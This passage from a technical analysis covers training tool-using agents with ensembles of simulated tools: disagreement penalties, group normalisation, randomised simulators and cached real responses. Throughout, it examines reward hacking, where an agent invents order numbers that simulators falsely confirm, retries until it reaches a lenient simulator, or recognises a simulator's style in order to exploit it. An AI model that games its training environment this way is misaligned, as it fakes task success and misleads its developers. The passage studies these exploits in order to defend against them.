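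Now suppose the order number is genuine, and the history already contains the order's price and payment card. All three simulators confirm a refund of £39.99 to the original card, so the outcome score and the field score are both 0. If the refund ID had counted as a fourth field, every pair would differ in one field of four, and a correct call would get a *u* of 0.25.

Comparing responses also misses the errors in EnvSimBench where the response was right but the state update was wrong, because the simulators would all return the same correct message. It would be better to have each simulator also list its state changes, as in the benchmark, and compare those lists.

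A shared history also hides errors after they first occur. If simulator A invents an address and its response enters the rollout, B and C receive that address in their context on the next call and base their responses on it. Disagreement is therefore highest when a simulator first invents something, and may then disappear for the rest of the rollout.

### Tools with varying answers and responses with varying wording

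*World Models* (2026), a survey, describes ensemble disagreement as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty. But sampled responses also differ when the tool's output varies, so disagreement has the same weakness as predicted noise. *Firefly* (2026), which builds training data from real tools, cites weather and stock tools, whose output changes over time, and fortune-telling tools, whose output is random on every call. If a search engine returns page X half the time and page Y otherwise, two simulators that reproduce this perfectly will still give different responses in half of all comparisons.

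Sampling each simulator more than once can correct for this:

$$u = D_{\mathrm{between}} - D_{\mathrm{within}}$$

D_between is the probability that responses from two different simulators differ, and D_within is the probability that two responses from the same simulator differ. For the two perfect search simulators, *u* = D_between − D_within = 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. If one always returned X and the other always returned Y, *u* would be 1 − 0 = 1. With three simulators and four samples each, every call requires twelve responses, of which the rollout uses one. Sampling a single simulator repeatedly takes less compute but provides only D_within.

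The correction assumes that a simulator's own variation resembles the tool's. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) describe language-model user simulators as nearly deterministic, whereas real people vary a great deal. If each search simulator returns the same page every time, but the page differs between simulators, the subtraction removes nothing. The penalty is then more justified, because simulators that never vary misrepresent the tool.

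Differences in wording can also cause false alarms. "Refund of £39.99 issued" and "We have returned £39.99 to your card" have the same content, but a character comparison would rate them as dissimilar. Embeddings would place them close together, but may also place "refund approved" close to "refund not approved", a difference the penalty must detect. Two tool responses are equivalent if they lead to the same grade and leave the agent with the same options. Developers can approximate this test by extracting the status, amounts and identifiers into common fields and having a judge model compare only the remaining text.

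Token entropy is a poor sign of simulator error because it rises when a simulator has several good ways to phrase the same message and stays low when the simulator is confidently wrong. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) tested seventeen uncertainty measures computed from a learned simulator's predictions. When the world changed or a simulated rollout drifted, the measures barely moved or moved in the wrong direction.

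### Shared errors

Agreement is reassuring only if simulators rarely make the same mistake. Let *q* be the probability that a simulator errs on a call, ρ the probability that a second simulator also errs when the first does, and *c* the probability that their wrong responses match. Assume that the tool has a single correct response and that both simulators err equally often. Their responses differ if exactly one of them errs, or if both err in different ways, so the probability of disagreement is

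$$D = 2q(1-\rho) + q\rho(1-c) = q\,\big(2 - \rho(1+c)\big)$$

MOPO's guarantee requires *u* to be at least as large as the error, which here is *q*. D meets this requirement only if ρ(1 + *c*) ≤ 1. The error rate cancels, so the condition depends on how strongly the errors coincide.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured *c* on multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. For 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, whose questions have more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. The rate was higher for models from the same company or with the same architecture. It was also higher for more accurate models, even after accounting for company and architecture, so picking the three best models as simulators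 makes the problem worse. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the rate averaged 87% on legal questions.

The condition holds for ρ up to 0.70 when *c* is 0.42, up to 0.63 when *c* is 0.60, and up to 0.53 when *c* is 0.87. When the only question is whether a call succeeded, there is only one possible wrong answer, so *c* is 1 and the condition holds only if the second simulator shares at most half of the first one's errors.

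Multiple-choice results may overstate *c* for other fields, because an amount or a date can be wrong in many ways, while an exam question offers only a few tempting options. Mistakes in the benchmark also account for some of the apparent errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same supposedly wrong answer. In six of them, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was right.

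Nobody seems to have measured ρ for tool simulators, but the EnvSimBench results imply that it is at least 0.70 for state updates. Even the best model failed on 77% of state-changing calls, and two models that fail this often must both fail on at least 54% of those calls. Their disagreement about the state would then match the error rate only if they produced the same wrong state in no more than about 43% of their shared failures.

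The refund example suggests another cause of shared errors. None of the simulators has the order database, so each must judge an invented order number by whether it looks plausible. A simulator from another company would lack the database too. An average ρ is also a poor guide to shared errors on the calls the policy will learn to make, because the policy gains most from calls where all the simulators err together.

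Mixing models can still make disagreement more informative. Jiang also tested teams that combined Qwen3.5-27B with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. These teams disagreed less often than five copies of Qwen, but the detection score for vote counting rose from 0.647 to 0.675 on one benchmark and from 0.798 to 0.881 on another.

Another option is to treat any dissent as a warning, even from a single model. In the Colombian study, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. At least one model therefore disagreed with the majority on nearly all the questions the majority got wrong. Models presumably also disagreed on many questions the majority got right, so an agent trained this way would be penalised for those too.

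### What group normalisation does to the penalty

A penalty that is the same for all attempts in a group disappears when the formula subtracts the group's mean reward. Suppose all eight attempts at the kettle refund use an invented order number and each has a *u* of 2/3. Every reward is then 1 − 2λ/3, so every advantage is zero, however large λ is.

The penalty can work while only some attempts cheat. In the original group, three attempts guessed and succeeded, and three of the five that looked up the order succeeded. If each guess has a *u* of 2/3 and each lookup has a *u* of 0, then with λ at 1 a guess earns 1/3, less than the lookups' average of 0.6. The average advantage becomes −0.41 for guessing and +0.24 for looking up, so the update now favours the correct procedure, as it would for any λ above 0.6.

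When every rollout in a group succeeds, normalisation magnifies small differences in disagreement. For example, if four successful rollouts have total disagreements of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 and λ is 1, their rewards are 1, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, with a mean of 0.985 and a standard deviation of 0.0112. The advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. λ cancels in such a group, so a λ of 0.001 gives the same advantages. If the last two rollouts fail instead, the standard deviation is 0.51, and the difference of 0.01 between the two successes changes the advantage by only 0.02. The same difference therefore has about 46 times as much effect when all four succeed. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two rollouts, normalisation keeps only the sign of the difference, which makes the effect even stronger.

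Without an uncertainty penalty, a group of identical successes provides no training signal, and *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) treats such groups as wasted data. Adding a penalty makes disagreement between simulators the only signal in these groups. As the policy improves, more of its groups are unanimous, so more of its training consists of seeking calls on which the simulators happen to agree.

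Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, reports training runs that collapsed with a similar signal. The agents, mostly trained in the simulated household ALFWorld, earned a small bonus when their predictions of the next observation improved. In groups where every attempt failed the task, only this bonus and a small penalty for invalid actions distinguished the attempts. Runs with λ at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 ended with success rates of 1%, 0% and 1%. The agents had settled into situations that they could predict almost perfectly but where they achieved nothing. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored success to the level of training without the bonus. Skipping the groups in which all attempts failed left success 9.9 points below that level.

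Wang's code normalised individual steps instead of whole rollouts, pooling the steps across the group. With up to 200 values in the pool, an advantage can reach about 14, compared with 1.5 for a pool of four, so penalising each call separately is riskier than applying one total penalty per rollout. The parallel with simulator disagreement is loose because Wang's bonus rewarded the policy's own predictions, although a penalty on disagreement also favours predictable responses. The work is also a single-author preprint.

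### Changing the normalisation or the penalty

The table compares four treatments with λ at 1. In the last two, a rollout counts as suspect if its *u* is above 0.3.

| Treatment | Three guesses, five lookups: average advantage | Four successes, *u* from 0 to 0.03 | All eight attempts guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract λ*u*, divide by standard deviation | guess −0.41, lookup +0.24 | +1.34 to −1.34 | 0 |
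| Subtract λ*u*, no division | guess −0.17, lookup +0.10 | +0.015 to −0.015 | 0 |
| Drop suspect rollouts | guess absent, lookup 0 | 0 | no rollouts left |
| Give suspect rollouts a reward of 0 | guess −0.77, lookup +0.46 | 0 | 0 |

No treatment removes the exploit once every attempt in the group uses it, because there is no attempt without the exploit left to reinforce. The defence therefore has to be in place before that happens.

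Leaving out the division is the simplest change, and it restores the influence of λ. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports that the division can give rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 much the same advantages as 0, 0.5 and 1, and that training without it improved faster and reached higher rewards. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division helped when rewards were graded and noisy, but made no difference when they were exactly 0 or 1. A disagreement score turns exact 0-or-1 rewards into graded, noisy ones. Removing the division also shrinks the updates, by a factor of nearly three for one success in a group of eight according to *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), so developers may need to rescale them.

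The evidence on normalisation is mixed. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trained recommendation models on rewards averaged over up to 40 people. Normalisation could give one person's vote the same weight as all 40 together, and one run diverged after about 850 steps. But dividing by each group's standard deviation helped in other runs that used a smaller model and controlled answer length. Graded penalties can also be useful. *ToolSciVer* (2026) reports smoother training when penalties for malformed calls and failed executions were graded instead of sparse. Those penalties mark real mistakes by the agent, whereas a disagreement of 0.01 may only reflect a judge model's error.

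Penalising disagreement only above a threshold removes most such slips, but doesn't by itself limit the effect of the rest. If one of four successful rollouts exceeds the threshold by 0.01 and is penalised only for the excess, normalisation still gives it an advantage of −1.73.

Dropping suspect rollouts keeps training from reinforcing the exploit but doesn't discourage it. In the refund group, this removes the three guesses, so training compares the lookups only with one another. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses a gradual version for uncertain reward models, moving a rollout's advantage closer to zero the less reliable its reward is. Giving suspect rollouts a reward of 0 does discourage the exploit, and in the refund group it produces exactly the advantages that real tools would give. However, it also counts an honest rollout with an unusual call as a failure,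 as MOReL does.

Developers could also keep the penalty out of the normalised reward. *ARES* (2025) shows that a different penalty, on how far the policy drifts from its starting point, increases the variance of the advantages when it is part of the reward but not when it is a separate term in the training objective. For simulator disagreement, the advantage could be the normalised task reward minus λ(*u*ᵢ − mean(*u*)). A disagreement of 0.03 would then have a small effect in every group.

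### When the penalty discourages asking

The most useful calls are often those whose answers nobody can predict. Suppose the agent asks for a customer's orders, and the history doesn't contain them. Three simulators without a database invent three different lists, so *u* is close to 1. One list enters the history, and all three simulators then approve the refund based on it. If they also approve a refund when the agent skips the lookup and invents an order number, that guess has a *u* of 0. With λ at 0.5, looking up the order earns about 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 and guessing earns 1, so the penalty makes the exploit more attractive relative to the lookup.

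Research on exploration treats disagreement as an opportunity to learn. *EpicWorldModel* (2026), a planning method, justifies its measure of disagreement as a sign of how much the agent could learn from an action. In deployment, an order lookup reduces the agent's uncertainty, and Oh and colleagues argue that any account of uncertainty in agents should include this reduction. In simulated training, the uncertainty penalty lowers the agent's reward when the lookup's result is uncertain, without crediting the agent for the uncertainty that the lookup resolves.

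Giving all simulators the same customer record at the start of a rollout would address the cause, because they would then return the same list of orders and could use the record to reject an invented order number. Where no record exists, developers could penalise only differences that affect the grade. Three different invented lists would then incur no penalty if each contained a refundable kettle. This penalty is closer to the one-step error G, which counts a wrong response only to the extent that it changes the reward the agent can still get. However, the penalty requires simulating the rest of the task from each response, which multiplies the computation again.

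### The evidence for tool agents

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to penalise disagreement among language-model tool simulators during reinforcement learning. The closest tests of this kind of penalty are in robotics. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) repeated the MOPO-PPO training of a walking robot with a newly trained ensemble. A larger penalty weight λ narrowed the gap between reward in imagined rollouts and reward under simulated physics, but also lowered the imagined reward.

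For language models, researchers have applied the idea to the grader. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes two ways to combine several reward models, networks trained to score responses. One takes the lowest score, and the other takes the average and subtracts a multiple of the variance. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) uses a single model that also estimates its own uncertainty, and subtracts λ*u* from its score. Neither method would catch the false refund, because every grader would score a confirmed refund as a success.

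A larger body of work measures the policy's uncertainty. Oh and colleagues tested whether the token probabilities of GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 predict failure on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The detection scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.66, in many cases close to chance. Lin and colleagues found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the current step number. Even a good measure of policy uncertainty would not replace *u*, because a policy that has learned an exploit may be entirely confident in it.

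The policy's model also poorly estimates the probabilities of responses that other models write. Oh and colleagues found that the agent's model assigned markedly different probabilities to simulated users' messages than the model that wrote them. They suggest using a separate language model as an approximate world model, which would bring the estimate closer to simulator disagreement.

*SELAUR* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rewards the policy's uncertainty instead of penalising it. It gives failed rollouts more reward when the policy was less certain of its words, to encourage exploration. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, success rose from 67.6% to 76.6% on the shopping benchmark WebShop and from 88.3% to 89.1% in ALFWorld. A variant that gave failures negative rewards reached 75.4% on WebShop but fell to 85.2% in ALFWorld, below the method without an uncertainty term. These results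 concern exploration in fixed benchmark environments, so they don't show whether penalising simulator disagreement would help.

Researchers could run a first test without reinforcement learning by running several simulators on the calls in EnvSimBench, computing *u* and checking whether it is higher where the simulators are wrong. That would also give the missing value of ρ. Errors that change the verdict on a task matter most, and *Gecko* (2026), a tool simulator, offers a way to count them, in which a judge model assesses the same solutions with real and with simulated tool responses. The judge recognised 96.7% of the correct solutions with real responses and 91.3% with simulated ones, and it rejected 87.5% of the incorrect solutions in both cases.

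A training experiment would need a control with shuffled penalties, because any variation in reward changes the training signal from unanimous groups. In *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026), for example, models trained with an extra score for mathematical reasoning did 1.23 points better on average than models trained with random scores, but the 95% interval ran from −0.06 to 2.54.

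## Training against varied simulators

An ensemble can also defend against exploitation without a penalty. Developers keep the ordinary reward but switch simulators between rollouts, so a trick that relies on one simulator's mistake fails with the others. The simulators may be different language models, or one model with different prompts, injected errors or temperatures (which control how randomly the model chooses words). Roboticists call this approach domain randomisation. It needs only one response per tool call, and nobody has to decide which differences between responses matter.

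### Averaging and the worst case

Write J_k(π) for the average reward of a policy π with simulator *k*, out of *K* simulators. If training picks a simulator at random for each rollout, it maximises the average over all of them. The stricter alternative is to maximise the reward with whichever simulator the policy does worst:

$$J_{\mathrm{avg}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J_k(\pi), \qquad J_{\mathrm{worst}}(\pi) = \min_k J_k(\pi)$$

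Suppose four simulators, A to D, take turns answering the support agent's calls, and only A confirms refunds for invented order numbers. The table compares five behaviours:

| Behaviour | A | B | C | D | Average | Worst | Real tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Always guess | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Guess first, look up if refused | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
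| Exploit an error that all four share | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Search by phone number | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Always guessing scores below looking up the order by both measures. Guessing first is harder to remove because, with B, C and D, the refused guess only wastes a turn. That lowers success from 0.6 to 0.5, and the gain with A more than makes up for it. The exploit therefore still scores higher than looking up the order on average, but lower in the worst case.

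More generally, let *h* be the success rate of the honest behaviour, *q* the share of simulators on which an exploit always succeeds, and *c* what the exploit costs on the others. Averaging favours the exploit if

$$q(1-h) > (1-q)\,c$$

With *h* = 0.6 and *q* = 1/4, training still favours the exploit if it lowers reward on the other simulators by less than 0.13. If the exploit works on only one simulator in twenty, that limit falls to 0.02. If training optimises worst-case reward instead, any reduction rules out the exploit, as long as it fails on at least one simulator.

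Neither method removes an error that all four simulators share, so correlated errors limit this defence as they limit the penalty. Worst-case training can also be distorted by an error in a single simulator. Searching by phone number is honest and works best in reality, but D wrongly rejects most of these searches, so worst-case training favours the ordinary lookup. If D rejected every refund, all behaviours would have a worst score of 0 and the policy would learn nothing.

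### Worst-case training in practice

*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra et al., 2016) can train a policy for its average return across simulators, its worst-case return, or an objective between the two. The simulators were versions of one physics engine with different values for a robot's mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia. Each update sampled 240 versions, ran one rollout in each, and trained the policy only on the fraction ε of rollouts with the lowest returns. Setting ε to 1 averages over all the rollouts, and smaller values bring the objective closer to the worst case.

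Rajeswaran and colleagues then tested policies on a grid of physical settings. Reducing ε from 0.5 to 0.1 lowered the mean return only slightly, from 3,122 to 3,063, but raised the 10th percentile from 1,196 to 2,848. Reducing it further to 0.05 lowered the mean to 2,889 and the 10th percentile to 2,633. Using a small ε from the start made learning unstable, because the method mostly discouraged bad rollouts before the policy had found good ones. They therefore used plain averaging for the first 100 of 200 updates.

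Varying the simulator gave some protection even against differences that the ensemble did not contain. In one experiment, torso mass was the same in every training version and only the other three properties varied. The resulting policy still worked across a broad range of masses, though less well than one trained on varied masses. All these tests used the same physics engine, so they measure robustness to changed settings, not to errors such as false confirmations.

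The selection step also needs changing for tool agents with rewards of 0 or 1. If at least a quarter of the attempts fail, the lowest quarter contains only failures, and comparing them gives advantages of zero. Developers could instead run several attempts with each simulator and train on the attempts from the one with the lowest average. But with eight attempts each, a success rate of 0.6 has a standard error of 0.17, which is larger than the 0.1 difference in the table that exposes guessing first. They would have to pool results over many tasks to find the worst simulator reliably.

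Averaging has a complication too, caused by group normalisation. If a group mixes simulators, some attempts get a higher advantage merely because their simulator was lenient. Using one simulator per group avoids this, but dividing by the standard deviation then gives some simulators more influence than others. Suppose half of all attempts guess first, and that guessing first succeeds 45% of the time with B, C and D. Guessing first then has an average reward of 0.59, so averaging should favour looking up. But in large groups, the average advantage of guessing first is 1.0 higher than that of looking up with A, and only 0.30 lower with each of the others. The gap is larger with A because most attempts succeed there, which makes the standard deviation smaller. Averaged over the four simulators, guessing first has an advantage 0.02 higher than looking up, so the update favours it. Leaving out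 the division removes this distortion.

### A simulated user at two temperatures

The most direct evidence that variation can reduce exploitation comes from *LOGIGEN*, which trained two agents from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same subset of tasks, without preparatory fine-tuning. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user for both agents, at a temperature of 0.1 for one and 1.0 for the other. At 0.1 a model nearly always chooses its most probable wording, so the first agent trained with a much more predictable user. *LOGIGEN* then tested both agents on τ²-bench with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the simulated user, and also with GPT-4.1, which neither agent had encountered in training.

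The agent trained with the predictable user earned higher training rewards throughout, and they rose faster. Its scores also stayed high with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the test user, but with GPT-4.1 they rose at first and then fell. In the retail tasks, the GPT-4.1 scores peaked around training step 600 to 700 and then dropped sharply. The agent trained at temperature 1.0 had lower training rewards, but its scores with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved, and it eventually overtook the other agent. The paper reports these results only as curves, so the size of the reversal is hard to state.

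An agent that exploits its training simulator should earn rising reward with that simulator while its success with another falls. The first agent showed this pattern, and greater variation prevented it. The paper suggests that the first agent learned phrasings that drew extra hints or favourable replies from DeepSeek-V3.2, but it gives no example of such a conversation, and GPT-4.1 is only a substitute for real customers. Some of the decline in success could be ordinary overfitting to one model's way of writing.

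This experiment used real tools. Every call ran on an SQLite database whose built-in rules rejected forbidden changes, and success depended on the database's final state. A language model simulated only the user, so the agent could not have benefited from a false confirmation by a tool. The result therefore applies to simulated tools only by analogy.

For a tool simulator, a higher temperature would help only if the simulator's probabilities of accepting and rejecting the exploit are close. Suppose its answer to an invented order number depends on a single token, and at temperature 1.0 it confirms the refund 55% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises that to 88%. Guessing beats the lookup's 60% at the low temperature but not at the high one. If the simulator confirms 90% of invented numbers at temperature 1.0, guessing beats the lookup at both temperatures. The paper treats temperature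 as a first step and recommends using different underlying models, varied personas and users who interrupt or make mistakes.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, trained agents with simulated users of two sizes, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. After four passes through the training tasks, the agents did better with their own training simulator, by 3.9 and 8.8 points, but after eight passes the order had reversed. An advantage with the training simulator at one point in training is therefore weak evidence of exploitation, and the trend over time in the LOGIGEN experiment is more informative.

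### Varied behaviour from one simulator

Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) built variation into a single simulator in *MIMESIS*. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to act like real users, including 13 behaviours that assistant models rarely show when playing a user. These include keeping a criterion hidden, gradually changing the request and refusing to answer a clarifying question. They then froze the simulator and used it to train an agent with reinforcement learning. They trained a second agent the same way, but with GPT-5.5 as the user.

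Both agents then worked on eight sets of tasks, three of them new, with nine user models that neither had met in training:

| Test user | Trained with GPT-5.5 | Trained with MIMESIS |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 26.85 | 31.10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.75 | 27.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26.53 | 29.73 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26.33 | 30.88 |
| Kimi K3 | 24.51 | 28.21 |
| Ditto-8B | 27.59 | 29.76 |
| Osim-8B | 25.68 | 29.27 |
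| HumanLM-8B | 26.96 | 30.67 |
| Sotopia-7B | 24.72 | 29.00 |
| Mean | 26.10 | 29.54 |

Adding a coaching method, which turns the simulator's private reasoning into feedback on the agent's replies, raised the mean to 31.09.

The gains show better generalisation to new simulated users. It is unclear whether the agent exploited its simulator less, because the experiment does not compare each agent's training reward with its later scores. MIMESIS is both more realistic and more varied than GPT-5.5, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of realism and variety. The improvement appears with all nine users, but all nine tests used the same trained agents, so they reveal little about how much the result would change if the training were repeated.

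Phan and colleagues separately tested how realistic simulated users are by running the same GPT-5.5 agent with real and simulated users on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with real people, but in 82.4% to 84.4% when any of three leading commercial models played the user. Switching among those three models would have barely reduced the gap of about 20 points, because they all make the task too easy. Since the test used only one agent, it can't show whether the gap differs between policies, which would mislead training.

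Phan and colleagues kept their simulator frozen while the agent trained. Updating a population of simulated partners along with the agent would add variety, but Suh and colleagues warn that the partners and the agent can settle on conventions that fail with people.

### Varied inputs

In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) applied domain randomisation to tool calling. They collected 22 kinds of disturbance, each based on a documented failure, such as typing errors in the request, two tools with the same name, misleading tool descriptions and calls that time out. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 4,000 tasks containing 16 of these kinds. They kept failures during execution, such as timeouts, for the test. They compared the trained model with a public model that had received the same training on undisturbed tasks.

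On 199 undisturbed test tasks the two models were about equally accurate, at 64.3% and 63.8%. On the disturbed versions, the model with varied training scored 46.3% and the other 40.4%. The largest improvement was on misleading tool names and descriptions, where the loss of accuracy shrank from 45.0 to 33.1 points. The loss from execution failures also shrank, from 31.5 to 23.1 points, even though the training included no such failures. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to persistence, as the model was more likely to try again after an error than to give up.

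Part of this gain may only undo damage from the earlier training. Before any reinforcement learning, the same Qwen model lost 23.7 points to execution failures, close to the 23.1 points it lost after varied training (each figure has a 95% margin of about 7 points). The model with varied training still answered more of the disturbed tasks correctly, because its accuracy without disturbances was also higher.

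The experiment measures robustness but cannot measure exploitation. Training used fixed examples, and the reward compared each call with the correct one, so there was no simulator whose errors the model could exploit. The tests were also all single requests, so they did not include the long sequences of calls in which simulator errors accumulate.

### Keeping each rollout consistent

Variation can also make the simulated world inconsistent. If every call goes to a different simulator, one may accept a voucher that another has just rejected, or apply a different rule about return dates. The shared history prevents some of this, but not contradictions about facts that no response has mentioned yet.

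Inconsistency also creates new exploits. Suppose the agent can retry a refused refund, and each attempt goes to one of the four simulators at random. Only A confirms invented order numbers, so each attempt has a 25% chance of success. The probability of at least one confirmation is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%, after four attempts and 90% after eight. Training would then reinforce the persistence that helped in AgentRobustBench, but only because retrying makes the agent more likely to reach A. A single simulator at a high temperature has the same problem if it decides each attempt independently.

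The usual solution is to choose one simulator at the start of a rollout and keep it to the end. Rajeswaran and colleagues kept their physical settings the same for all 1,000 steps of a rollout. With tool simulators, the prompt and any invented rules should stay fixed too, and a repeated call should get the same answer unless something relevant has changed. If B rejects an invented order number once, it then rejects that number every time, so repeated guessing succeeds only in the quarter of rollouts that use A.

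If the simulator stays fixed, a language-model agent may recognise it by its style, because the agent reads the whole history. When the first response looks like A's, the agent could guess, and otherwise it could look up the order. It would then score 1.0 with A and 0.6 with the rest, an average of 0.7, which beats honest behaviour. Under the worst-case score, the exploit would tie with honest behaviour at 0.6, so training would neither encourage nor discourage it. Giving all simulators the same response format would make them harder to tell apart.

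### Keeping the task learnable

Variation can also remove information the agent needs to succeed. Bao and colleagues tested this by randomly removing sentences from a simulated user's replies. On τ²-bench, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with complete replies succeeded in 53.9% of tasks when tested with complete replies, and in 41.2% when 40% of the sentences were missing. The same model trained with 40% of the sentences missing did worse in both tests, succeeding in 47.1% of tasks with complete replies and 39.2% with incomplete ones.

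Mixing complete and incomplete replies, or removing more sentences as training went on, was no better. On the booking benchmark ToolWOZ, the mixture scored about 3 points higher with incomplete replies than training with complete ones did, but three runs of a single configuration differed by up to 6.1 points. The mixture and the gradual schedule lowered a 2-billion-parameter model's score with complete replies by 9 to 11 points.

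Part of the problem is that group-relative training gives every turn in a rollout the same credit, whether the rollout failed because the agent made a mistake or because the customer's date never reached it. Bao and colleagues had the agent record what it knew and what was missing, and compared turns from different rollouts that had reached the same situation. These changes, together with a small amount of preparatory fine-tuning, raised the 2-billion-parameter model's success on ToolWOZ with incomplete replies from 72.0% to 76.8%. Randomised training may therefore need a better learning signal as well as better simulators.

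Other developers limit the variation itself. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes adding tool failures, inconsistent responses and partial results during training while keeping every task solvable. The disturbances increase gradually, so the agent does not spend early training on tasks too noisy to learn from. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) takes a similar approach with failed, shortened and misleading tool responses, and adjusts their difficulty as training proceeds.

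Such disturbances prepare an agent for unreliable tools, but they don't necessarily reduce the advantage of an exploit. In the original refund example, with a single simulator that accepts invented order numbers, guessing takes one call and the honest procedure takes two. If every call fails 20% of the time and the agent cannot retry, the success rate of guessing falls from 100% to 80%, and that of the honest procedure falls from 60% to 38% (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8). Guessing's lead grows from 40 to 42 percentage points because random failures favour shorter procedures. Removing the exploit requires varying how the simulators respond to invented order numbers, so that at least some reject them.

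## Tying simulated answers to recorded real responses

Varying the simulators does not help when they all lack the same facts, such as the contents of the shop's order database. A cache, which stores recorded calls to the real tool and its responses, supplies some of those facts.

Developers use recorded real responses in three ways. Exact replay returns the stored response when the policy repeats a recorded call. Generation from the nearest recordings finds the most similar stored calls and has a language model write a response based on them. Fine-tuning trains the simulator on recorded pairs of requests and responses, after which it writes each response without looking anything up. A fourth design stores the simulator's own earlier answers instead of real responses, which makes the simulator consistent but doesn't correct its false answers.

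The table applies each design to the refund tool, assuming that the simulator looks up calls by the tool's name and arguments alone:

| Design | Recorded order | Invented order number | Same refund requested twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact replay | Real response | No entry, so an error or a live call | Success both times |
| Generation from the nearest recordings | Real response, or one adapted from it | Error if the model notices the difference, otherwise an adapted success | Success both times |
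| Fine-tuning on recordings | Generated response | Generated response, true or false | Depends on whether the simulator sees the history |
| Memory of its own answers | Generated once, then repeated | Generated once, then repeated | Success both times if the first succeeded |

### Replay and the tool's state

The last column shows how a genuine recording can produce a false confirmation. The real tool refunds an order once and rejects the second request. A cache that doesn't track the first refund replays the recorded success, which came from an earlier state of the shop's database, so the policy could refund the same order repeatedly in training.

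*TVCACHE* (2026) avoids this by reusing a result only if the sandbox, the isolated environment where the tools run, is in exactly the same state as when the tool first produced that result. It arranges calls in a graph in which every path from the root is a sequence of calls, so a second refund has a different place in the graph from the first. Requiring the same state makes matches rarer. If the tools have no state, 10 recordings cover an agent's 10 possible calls, but covering every sequence of three calls takes 1,000. When no recorded result matches, *TVCACHE* can still run the call in the sandbox.

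Replay is simplest when tools have no state and the policy cannot vary their arguments. *MM-VeriAgent* (2026) trains an agent to detect misinformation in image-text pairs, using tools that retrieve passages, caption images and compute forensic scores. Each output depends only on the tool and the pair, so there are few possible calls. Calls missing from the cache go to the live tool.

Free-text arguments make it harder for a cache to cover the tool calls an agent makes. *MTA-Agent* (2026), which trains a search agent, caches responses from web search, page reading, two kinds of image search and text recognition. Some of the cached entries come from the agent's rollouts early in training, so they match the calls an early policy makes. As training changes the policy's queries, fewer of those queries may match the cache.

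### How Firefly builds its cache

*Firefly* combines exact replay with generation from the nearest recordings. It starts from about 3,000 public servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between language models and tools. A language model keeps only servers whose tools have no memory between calls, require no login, describe their parameters clearly and do something non-trivial, which leaves 240 servers with 993 tools. The refund tool would be excluded because it needs memory and a login, as would most tools for bookings, payments or accounts. *Firefly*'s results therefore mainly concern tools that look things up, where false confirmations of an action are rare.

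A language model then judges which tools produce outputs that other tools could use as inputs, giving a graph with about 83,000 links. In a pilot without this graph, the exploring model combined unrelated tools, and nearly all the resulting tasks needed only one lookup. With the graph, Claude Sonnet 4.5 starts from one tool and repeatedly chooses the next from a random selection of tools linked to those it has already used. Every call runs on a live server, and the pipeline records the tool, arguments and response. This exploration produced 9,749 trajectories.

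Next, *Firefly* builds tasks backwards from these recordings. The model selects some calls from a trajectory and writes a question that can be answered from their responses. In one trajectory it had looked up the registration records of two websites, and the resulting task was to find whether amazon.com or netflix.com was registered first, and by how many years. The reference answer (amazon.com, by three years) comes from the recorded responses, so at least one recorded sequence of calls leads to it. An automatic check for clarity, realism and similar criteria kept 5,144 of 9,275 candidate tasks. The researchers set aside 200 of them for testing.

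During training, the policy's calls go to the cache instead of the live servers. If a call matches a recorded one exactly, the policy receives the stored response. Otherwise, a search finds the most similar recorded calls, and a language model, Qwen3-30B, compares them with the new one. If the calls mean the same thing, for example if they differ only in whether a search term is plural, the model returns a stored response unchanged. If they differ in a minor detail, such as the requested file format, it writes a new response based on the stored ones. If they differ in meaning, it returns an error.

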